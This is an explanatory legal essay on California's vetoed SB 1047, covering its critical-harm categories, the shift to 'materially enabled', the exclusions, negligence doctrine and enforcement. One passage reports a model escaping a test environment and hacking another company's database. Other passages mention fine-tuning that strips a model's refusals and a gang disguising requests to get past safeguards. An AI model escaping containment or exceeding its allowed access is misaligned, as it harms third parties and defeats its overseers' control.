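# California's SB 1047: developer liability for critical harms and for misuse by others

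## What the bill proposed and which harms it covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that neglected those duties. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of the argument over the bill was about whether a developer should also be held responsible when a criminal uses its model to cause a catastrophe.

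Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the groups behind the bill, posed a harder version of the question in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024). If a developer releases a safe model and a bad actor then alters it until it is highly dangerous, is the original developer still responsible? The answer to either version depends on which harms count and how the law already treats people whose carelessness gives a criminal an opening.

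### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. On the day he introduced it, his office listed dangers that included novel biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The California Legislature gave a similar reason in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. It found that without proper human control, future AI might help people create and spread weapons of mass destruction.

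*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the official dates and vote counts. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, 48 to 16. The Senate then had to vote on the amendments, and it approved them on 29 August, 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Slightly different numbers are still in circulation. On the day of the Assembly vote, Wiener's office gave an early count of 49 to 15 in *Senator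 Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (2024).

Legislators amended the bill ten times, five times in each house, so a criticism from April or July may concern wording that was gone by the end of August.

### Models, weights and developers

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A modern model consists of a vast array of numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand. Training runs enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the patterns in the data. The bill used the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, together with its cost, to define which models it covered. In the final text, these were broadly the models that cost over $100 million to train.

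Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open weights, which anyone can download. A company can watch for abuse and cut off a customer when it sells access, but it cannot recall weights it has published. In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (2024), the bill's supporters acknowledged that the duty to be able to shut a model down did not cover copies of released weights in other people's hands.

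Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, while someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing to discuss nerve agents. A third party can therefore misuse either the original model or an altered copy.

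The bill's "developer" was the person or company that performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one on a scale large enough to create a new covered model. Ordinary users were not developers, and neither was a firm that did a modest amount of fine-tuning. So if a small firm altered a covered model and a terrorist then used the altered copy, the bill's safety duties fell on neither of them. They fell on the company that had trained the original. (Government bodies were outside the definition altogether, because the bill defined a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.)

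The bill required each developer to have a safety and security protocol, a documented set of technical and organisational measures for managing a model's risks throughout its life, including the risks from copies that others might make or modify. Compliance with the protocol had to be a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. Several companies already had similar protocols. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, compared the bill's protocols with its Responsible Scaling Policy and with voluntary frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

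### Negligence and other people's crimes

California law already made companies liable for carelessness without SB 1047. Section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set out as the background law, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. This is negligence, the most general claim in tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence covers activities that pose foreseeable risks of injury to others. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if not the exact event.

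Suppose a contractor carelessly leaves explosives in an unlocked shed, and a thief steals them and blows up a bank. If the law treats the thief's deliberate crimes as a superseding cause, only the thief is liable.

California judges give juries the test in a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). The careless defendant must prove that the other person's criminal act came after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit "this type of act". If there is doubt whether a crime took place, the defendant must prove that too.

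The court decisions cited with the instruction differ on when a crime by someone else excuses a negligent defendant. *Koepke v. Loo* (1993) held that a crime will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. *Kane v. Hartford* (1979) observed that the old automatic rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity", but still looked for a particular and foreseeable hazard to a foreseeable class of victims. *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) is the most difficult for an AI company. It adopted the principle that a third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is the hazard that makes the defendant negligent. A developer whose tests show that its model can help with biological weapons will struggle to argue later that a biological attack was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan concludes from this sort of incentive that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating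 their models' risks in the first place.

The criminal and the developer can both be responsible for the harm. Under another standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility merely because someone else was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

It was still uncertain how courts would apply these rules to a general-purpose technology, since its makers are not usually liable for what criminals do with it. Anthropic addressed this point in a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic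 concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. On this view, the bill mostly strengthened and clarified existing tort law.

The argument for holding a developer liable for others' misuse depends on the developer's ability to prevent it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has a real ability to do so. That ability is much weaker once the weights are public and a user can fine-tune the refusals away, although the developer still chose to publish the weights.

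### The four kinds of critical harm

The bill's safety duties centred on "critical harm", which section 22602(g)(1) of the enrolled text defined by four categories. A harm qualified only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had caused it or "materially enabled" it, meaning that the model contributed to the harm without causing it.

| Category | How much harm | Whose conduct |
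|---|---|---|
| (A) Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | In practice, a person who makes or uses the weapon |
| (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | A model that carries out the attack, or a person who follows its precise instructions |
| (C) A model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | The model |
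| (D) Other grave harms to public safety and security | Severity comparable to (A) to (C) | Either |

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries qualified. It did set a specific dollar figure, which was to rise with inflation from 2026.

A weapon counted as a critical harm under (A) only if it was created or used "in a manner that results in mass casualties". Contaminating a port with a radiological device would not have qualified if few people were hurt, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. Nor would building a weapon that was never used. This category most plainly presupposes a human wrongdoer, and it has become less hypothetical since the veto. Ramakrishnan recounts that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats.

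Category (B) changed more than once. In the version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024, cyberattacks counted only if they caused enough monetary damage. An attack on hospital systems that killed hundreds of patients but did little other damage would have had to qualify under the catch-all. By June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million threshold. The supporters' August summary still mentions only the monetary threshold and is unreliable on this point. The final text then narrowed the category by requiring the model to conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it. An attack by a gang that used a model only to tidy up its code or translate its ransom notes would probably not have been covered.

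"Critical infrastructure" meant assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A power station in another state could presumably qualify only if Californians depended on it.

Category (C) differs from the others because it covers conduct by the model itself. A model cannot commit a crime under present law, so the drafters asked whether the same conduct by a human would be a Penal Code offence that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The conduct also had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The final test was narrower than April's, which covered any criminal conduct, and broader than June's, which covered only serious or violent felonies.

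The June wording referred to an imagined human "with the requisite mental state", so a guilty mind was already assumed. The enrolled text dropped those words, and a court might have had to decide what it means for a model's conduct to be reckless.

The line between (C) and human misuse is also not entirely clear. (C) covered soliciting a crime and aiding and abetting one, so it could have applied to a model that acted largely unsupervised in recruiting or assisting a human criminal. The simpler case is a model that does the damage alone. Ramakrishnan describes an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. Such conduct resembles what the drafters had in mind, but it would have been a critical harm only if it had caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

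### The dispute over the catch-all

The April version of the bill already included category (D), worded as "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". In July Anthropic asked legislators to remove what it called "a vague catch-all critical harm provision". It listed this among its minor changes, together with a request to exclude military and intelligence operations that served the national security objectives of the United States. The only reason it gave for both requests was that a company should not be liable for the government's authorised use of force. That reason supports the military exclusion but does little to support removing the catch-all, for which the only other argument is that the provision was vague.

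That argument has some merit. The bill would have required developers to plan and test against critical harms before releasing a model, and it is hard to design a test for a harm that nobody has named.

However, the three specific categories left gaps that look arbitrary, such as the contaminated port. They also missed a devastating cyberattack on targets that do not count as critical infrastructure if a human closely directed the model throughout. (B) excluded it because of the target, and (C) because of the supervision. The catch-all was also less open-ended than its nickname suggests. It covered only grave harms to public safety and security that were as severe as the listed harms. Courts commonly interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. A trading model that lost its owners $500 million would very likely not have qualified.

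The legislature kept the catch-all category, with slightly fuller wording, and did not add the military exclusion to the definition. However, a separate clause lifted the safety duties where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal body. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and set out its remaining concerns, which did not include the catch-all. Anthropic may have stopped worrying about it, or may have thought it too small to raise with a governor. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind, because it introduced its remaining requests with "such as".

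## When a developer answered for harm done by someone else

The bill counted a catastrophe in one of the four categories as a critical harm only if it was linked to a model in a specified way. When a human committed the crime, the wording of that link determined whether the developer could be held responsible at all. Legislators revised the wording several times during 2024, moving from a test of what a model was able to do to a test of what it had contributed, with three exclusions.

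### From "hazardous capability" to "materially enabled"

The test in the bill as introduced on 7 February was whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. A model would meet this test if it let a chemistry student make a nerve agent in a month when the student would otherwise have needed years of training, but not if it only saved the student an afternoon in a library.

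This test was strict. The comparison was with a world without covered models, so a developer could not defend itself by pointing to a rival's equally helpful model. An ability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. A model that refused every dangerous request would still have failed if specialists could remove the refusals by fine-tuning and show that the model had the knowledge.

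The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024), kept the test but changed the comparison, so that the imagined criminal now had access to any covered model with a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim this exemption by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. This version also explicitly addressed misuse by others. Before releasing a model without an exemption, a developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop "an individual" from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

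The test was removed two weeks later. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives the reasons. Under the old wording, the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed many people, because its creator could just as easily have stabbed them without it. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to leave out only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore moved that idea into a separate exclusion and defined critical harms as those "caused or enabled" by a covered model or derivative. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters, and they entered the printed bill on 20 June. The clause about outside experts was removed at the same time, but the final text still required developers to describe how their tests assessed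 the risks of later modifications.

The new wording covered the robot but was very broad. Almost anything that helps a criminal, even a translated email, "enables" the crime in some sense, and the bill's test no longer depended on how much harder the crime would have been without the model. The wording was still in the bill on 2 August, when Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener and quoted a passage on harms that a model may "cause or enable".

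The word "materially" was added later that month. Calvin lists it among the amendments that a committee approved on 15 August, so it probably first appeared in the printed version of 19 August. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the word was in the bill by 22 August. The dates in the table come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, which lists all twelve versions.

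| Version | Required link between model and harm |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Someone could use the model to enable a harm that would be "significantly more difficult" without any covered model |
| 5 June | The same, except that the criminal could still use exempt models |
| 20 June and 3 July | The model "caused or enabled" the harm |
| August (by the 22nd) and enrolled text of 3 September | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm, subject to three exclusions |

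Section 22603(a)(3)(C) of the enrolled text, on testing, still referred to the risk of a model "causing or enabling" a critical harm. This was probably a drafting oversight and would have made little difference, since the definition of critical harm already contained the word "materially". At most, developers would have had to test for slightly more than they had to prevent.

### The three exclusions

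The first exclusion in Section 22602(g)(2) covered harms that came from information a model had output, if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information elsewhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called its own June version of this exclusion imperfect. It worried that the exclusion would in effect give AI developers the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites against liability for what their users post. It also noted that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final wording addressed the second problem by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model or derivative.

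The August amendments added the words "ordinary person", which matter a great deal because language models learn largely from public text. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers with an expert's skill and so helps someone release a bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person could not have combined them, so the harm would still count.

This exclusion had a gap that would have grown as small models improved. A model that cost too little to be a covered model was a permissible "other source", so the makers of the largest models could have pointed to a growing amount of dangerous information available from small ones. Wiener's 2025 follow-up bill, SB 53, has tighter wording. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its exclusion applies only if the information is available in a substantially similar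 form from a source other than a foundation model, a term that is not limited to the most expensive systems.

Under the exclusion for combined software, harm from a covered model joined to other programs, including other models, counted only if the covered model had made a material difference to what the other software could do. Suppose a gang ran a conventional hacking program and used a covered model only to turn the program's logs into readable summaries. The program would have worked just as well without the model, so the harm would not have counted against the model's developer. The wording is awkward because it refers to the model's contribution to the software, when what matters is its contribution to the harm. SB 53 more simply requires that the model materially contributed to the harm.

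Under the last exclusion, a harm did not count unless the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Because this list included storage, a developer could be liable for an attack by people who had stolen poorly guarded weights.

Calvin explains this exclusion with the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If that person could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and access to the developer's model did not help, ordinary tort law would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. Calvin says the amendment confirmed that the bill would not override this rule.

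Few cases seem to fit the exclusion, because a covered model cost over $100 million to train and anyone who starts from a finished one saves most of that money. The exclusion works better for specialised tools. For example, a large language model adds nothing if a criminal trains it on toxicology data and it designs a poison that a small model trained on the same data would also have designed.

The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* offers a more general reading, in which judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for public information, where the drafters refused to let developers count other covered models as a public source. Under a but-for test, a developer could escape liability if a rival's covered model would have given the criminal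 the same help, because the harm might well have happened anyway. The February test had completely ruled out this argument about rivals, but the final text left it open.

### What the bill left to the courts

The enrolled text did not define "materially enabled", and it had no clause on how a criminal's decision to cause the harm would affect the developer's liability. A court would have had to settle both questions, most likely by drawing on negligence law.

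In California negligence cases, a cause must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Judicial Council's standard instruction, CACI No. 430, defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. "Materially enabled" could plausibly have meant much the same. Calvin's appeal to ordinary tort law supports that reading, but he worked for one of the bill's sponsors, and a court need not accept a sponsor's account of what the legislature meant. The phrase could also have required more, such as help that the criminal could not easily have found elsewhere.

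The missing clause on criminals is easier to resolve, at least for the definition of critical harm. A catastrophe would almost certainly still have counted as a critical harm if it involved a crime by someone else. The bill listed the use of biological weapons, which in practice means use by a person, and it covered harms that a model enabled without causing. If every deliberate crime had broken the link between the model and the harm, those words would have had almost no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make a statute's words pointless.

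The penalty provision is less clear. For most breaches by a developer, section 22606(a)(1) allowed a civil penalty only if the violation "causes" death, bodily harm or damage to property, among other losses, or is an imminent threat to public safety. The provision does not use the verb "enable". A developer's lawyers could have argued that the legislature chose the narrower word deliberately, and that the criminal caused the harm while the missing safety test merely allowed it.

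That argument would probably have failed in the typical case, because a defendant who blames a superseding crime must prove that the crime was unforeseeable. The bill required developers to assess, before release, whether their models could materially enable a critical harm. A developer that had done this could hardly call a biological attack unforeseeable, and one that had not would already have been in breach. The defence would have been stronger for harms under the catch-all category, which nobody had described in advance.

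Victims could also have sued for negligence without relying on the bill. Section 22608 preserved their existing rights and did not relieve anyone, including the criminal, of duties under other laws.

### A $700 million attack on a power utility

Suppose a gang uses a covered model to break into the control systems of a California power company and does $700 million of damage. This exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the Attorney General wants to know whether the developer is responsible.

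In one variant, the model provided only information from the manufacturer's online manual and a published security warning, both of which anyone could have found with a simple search. The exclusion for public information applies, so the attack is not a critical harm. The power company could still sue for negligence, but it would struggle to show that the developer's conduct made any difference. The result might change if the facts had been scattered across specialist engineering papers and the model had assembled them into a plan, as in Calvin's virology example.

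In another variant, the model found an unknown flaw in the control software, wrote the code to exploit it and gave the gang precise instructions for the attack. The gang could not have managed alone, so the model materially enabled a critical harm. But the Attorney General would still have to prove a violation that caused the damage. Suppose the developer had skipped the hacking tests that its own safety and security protocol required. If those tests would have revealed the danger, and the developer could then have blocked such requests, the Attorney General has a strong case. If the tests would have missed the danger, the developer has a serious defence, even though the gang needed its model.

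Now suppose the model gave the same decisive help to a gang, but the developer had tested the model thoroughly, trained it to refuse such requests and watched for suspicious accounts. The gang got past these safeguards by inventing a new way to disguise its requests. The attack is still a critical harm, because the definition does not depend on fault. But a developer that took reasonable care has not broken its duty of care, so the Attorney General could not recover a penalty for breaching it. The dispute would then be about whether the precautions were reasonable.

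### Could developers have foreseen the misuse?

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models, and that the bill would punish them for other people's misuse and make them defensive. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June. The Chamber wrote that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, since a developer could not foresee every harmful use, "let alone block" it.

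Li wrote before the bill included the terms "materially" and "reasonable care," and her objection was stronger against the July version. Her point about prediction is weak against the final version, because negligence requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm, and the bill named the main kinds. Nobody could have predicted the gang with the new disguise, and the developer would not have paid a penalty for failing to do so.

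The Chamber's point about blocking misuse is better. Anthropic's contrast with laptop makers is directly relevant to it, and also shows that "materially enabled" could settle little by itself. A laptop also materially enables a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the words, since the gang could not have attacked the power company without one. An AI developer and a laptop maker differ in their ability to prevent misuse. That difference raises a question about care, which is most difficult for developers who publish their weights.

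Anthropic also proposed a causal test under which a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that "materially contributed" to the disaster, even if a downstream actor had partly caused it. This test is clearer than the bill's because it ties the harm to the developer's failure and explicitly addresses the downstream actor's role. The enrolled text moved partway toward this test by requiring that a violation cause the harm.

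Andreessen Horowitz denied that the bill merely restated existing law. It argued that software developers currently face limited negligence claims, because contracts with users often bar claims for purely economic loss. That limit is real for a dissatisfied customer, but it would matter much less to a power company with wrecked equipment and no contract with the developer. The firm's argument was stronger for the bill's detailed duties and penalties, which were new. It also noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, but those laws punish the attacker and do not determine what a careless developer owes.

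### Later attempts at the same problem

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's words "caused or materially enabled", but it added a rule that SB 1047 lacked, for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design or security measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. A California court might have reached a similar rule under SB 1047, but under the New York bill developers would have known it in advance. The June version is not a safe guide to current New York law, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to remodel it on California's SB 53, which has no such rule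 among its exclusions.

Under California's AB 316, a 2025 bill that Newsom signed, people who develop, modify or use AI cannot defend a civil case by saying that the AI acted autonomously, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. A developer can still argue that a human criminal was to blame.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses SB 1047's vocabulary for the opposite purpose. As introduced, it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. Carelessness alone would not make such a developer liable for those harms. The protection covers only the largest disasters, those involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage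 to property rights. The developer in the $700 million attack would therefore get no protection and could face an ordinary negligence claim, but it could be immune if the same carelessness had helped someone kill 100 people with a chemical weapon.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description fits a model that escapes from a test and damages someone's systems. It fits the gang's attack less clearly, because the gang intended the harm even if the developer did not, and the outcome would depend on whose intention counts. Courts may consider developers' liability for human violence first under existing law, since eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 with complaints that include ChatGPT's alleged role in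 assisting or failing to discourage violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

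## The duty of reasonable care and the Attorney General's powers

The Attorney General could win a case against a developer only if the developer had breached a duty under the bill. Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled text contained most of these duties, including several that dealt directly with misuse by other people.

### The duties that dealt with misuse

Before training a covered model, a developer had to set up reasonable cybersecurity against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protection had to be appropriate to the risks, including "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded adversaries such as foreign intelligence services. A company that kept a dangerous model's weights on a poorly guarded server would have broken this duty whether or not anyone stole them. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled.

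The developer's safety and security protocol had to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with later modifications, and to address the possible use of the model to make dangerous modifications or to create another covered model. The bill defined modifications to include removing a model's safeguards, connecting it to tools or data, and building it into other software.

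Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, including internal company work, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and then take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards.

The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace critical harms back to the model, as far as reasonably possible. This might have meant keeping usage logs. The bill as introduced in February also required harms to be traceable to "any user responsible". The final text dropped that requirement, although finding the user matters a great deal when a person has misused the model.

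Section 22603(c) banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike most of the other duties, this one did not mention reasonable care. On a literal reading, a developer could have tested diligently, missed a danger and still broken the ban. A court might have avoided that result by asking only what the developer knew or should have known at the time, as negligence law does. The February bill had also banned developers from starting to train a model while such a risk remained, but the final text did not.

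The bill would have required developers to document their compliance by publishing a redacted protocol, hiring an independent auditor every year from 2026, and reporting safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. A senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. These documents would have given the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case.

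### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The February bill used two standards. A developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Otherwise, it needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce such a model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms.

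The 5 June version of the bill used "reasonable assurance" for both purposes and stated that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Andreessen Horowitz complained on 2 August that the bill gave no other guidance on its meaning.

Later that month, "reasonable care" replaced it throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He also pointed out that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, so courts would have had many decisions to draw on.

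The old standard of reasonable assurance depended on how confident a developer could be in the result, while reasonable care depended on how the developer behaved. Suppose a developer runs every test known to the field and finds nothing alarming, but no test can show whether expert fine-tuning would bring out dangerous skills in virology. The developer might be unable to give reasonable assurance, however hard it had worked. It could still show reasonable care if a sensible company in its position would have gone ahead.

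The change was smaller than it may sound. The bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and a sensible company might hold back a model whose dangers it could not measure. The June version had already softened part of the old standard by requiring safeguards sufficient to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, whereas the February bill had required safeguards sufficient to prevent the harms themselves.

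Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

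All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could not have won just by showing that its protocol was as good as its rivals', because the whole industry might have been careless. A single departure from the protocol would also not have been enough to prove the case against it. The last consideration partly addressed Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, since a developer that had not looked would have had a weaker defence.

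The list of considerations grew out of a provision in the February bill under which a new state agency would draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capabilities. In August, the list moved into the bill itself and applied to the duties in section 22603.

### How the Attorney General could have enforced the duties

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these duties. The proof required beyond the violation itself depended on the remedy the state sought.

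| Remedy | What the state needed besides a violation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Death, bodily harm, property damage or theft caused by the violation, or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| Damages | A loss caused by the violation | The size of the loss |
| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud | No fixed amount |
| Injunction | Normally a threat of irreparable injury | What the court considered appropriate |

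The enrolled text allowed penalties for harm much less severe than critical harm, although thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* says a developer could be fined only if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harms. A single injury could have been enough if a developer's breach of duty had caused it. A theft of model weights might also have qualified as "theft or misappropriation of property" if poor security had allowed it, even if the thieves never used the weights. But the duties were about preventing catastrophes, so a developer would not have owed a penalty for every accident involving its model.

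For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for any later one. The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training and excluded other development costs. The money would have gone to a state law enforcement fund, not to victims.

These sums are small beside the harms the bill was meant to prevent. If the developer of that $200 million model had carelessly enabled the $700 million attack on the power utility, the maximum first penalty would have been less than 3% of the damage. Damages were a far larger threat, but the bill did not specify whose losses the Attorney General could claim or who would receive the money. The February and June versions had specified damages "to persons aggrieved", and the final text omitted those words. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence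 of malice, oppression or fraud under section 3294 of the Civil Code, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to delay a release until the developer finishes its tests. The June version allowed injunctions only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat, and it expressly allowed a court to order a developer to delete a model. The August amendments removed the reference to deletion, but also the requirement of actual harm or an imminent threat. Calvin said this requirement was unnecessary because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

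That reassurance was probably too strong. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made it easier for government bodies to get temporary injunctions when they enforce a law that expressly provides for injunctions. If the government is reasonably likely to win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions and also allowed "any other relief" that a court considered appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case.

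Two further provisions would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. Contract terms would have been void if they waived liability under the bill or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to the model, so a developer could not have required a hospital using its model to cover the developer's liability. A court could also have made affiliated companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, for example by training the model in a subsidiary with no assets.

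### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

The August version changed when a court could impose penalties. The June version had allowed them for violations that harmed nobody, which was one of Anthropic's main objections in its July letter. Anthropic argued that safety testing was still a subject of original research, so the state might enforce the wrong practices. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and that the first product launch under that policy still uncovered many ambiguities.

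Anthropic wanted to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care.

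This would have let companies improve their methods without waiting for regulators. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any developer. Deterrence also works badly on people who do not believe in the danger. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting sceptics ignore such risks "at their own peril", although most of the harm would fall on other people.

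Anthropic got much of what it asked for. The August amendments tied penalties to harm or imminent danger, made the quality of the protocol relevant to reasonable care, and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, the agency that would have issued safety guidance. They also removed the threat of perjury charges over compliance documents, though Calvin noted that existing law on false statements to public agencies still applied. The deadline for reporting safety incidents stayed at 72 hours, instead of the 15 days Anthropic had requested.

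In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It still had doubts, including about the audits. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every duty, including reasonable care. An auditor might therefore judge a company careless long before any harm occurred. Anthropic found the wording ambiguous, though it did not expect unnecessary enforcement and companies did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations.

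Its other doubt was about injunctions, which it called "a vector for overreach" because the Attorney General could use them to enforce the whole bill before anyone was hurt. The two doubts are connected, since a critical audit report would have gone to the Attorney General and could have supported a request for one. Still, the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, and it would have been much weaker without some power to act before they happened.

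### Did the bill create new liability?

Senator Scott Wiener's earlier outline bill, SB 294, proposed "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks, according to his *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 1047 proposed more limited liability, and Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had rejected both automatic liability for damage and a right for members of the public to sue.

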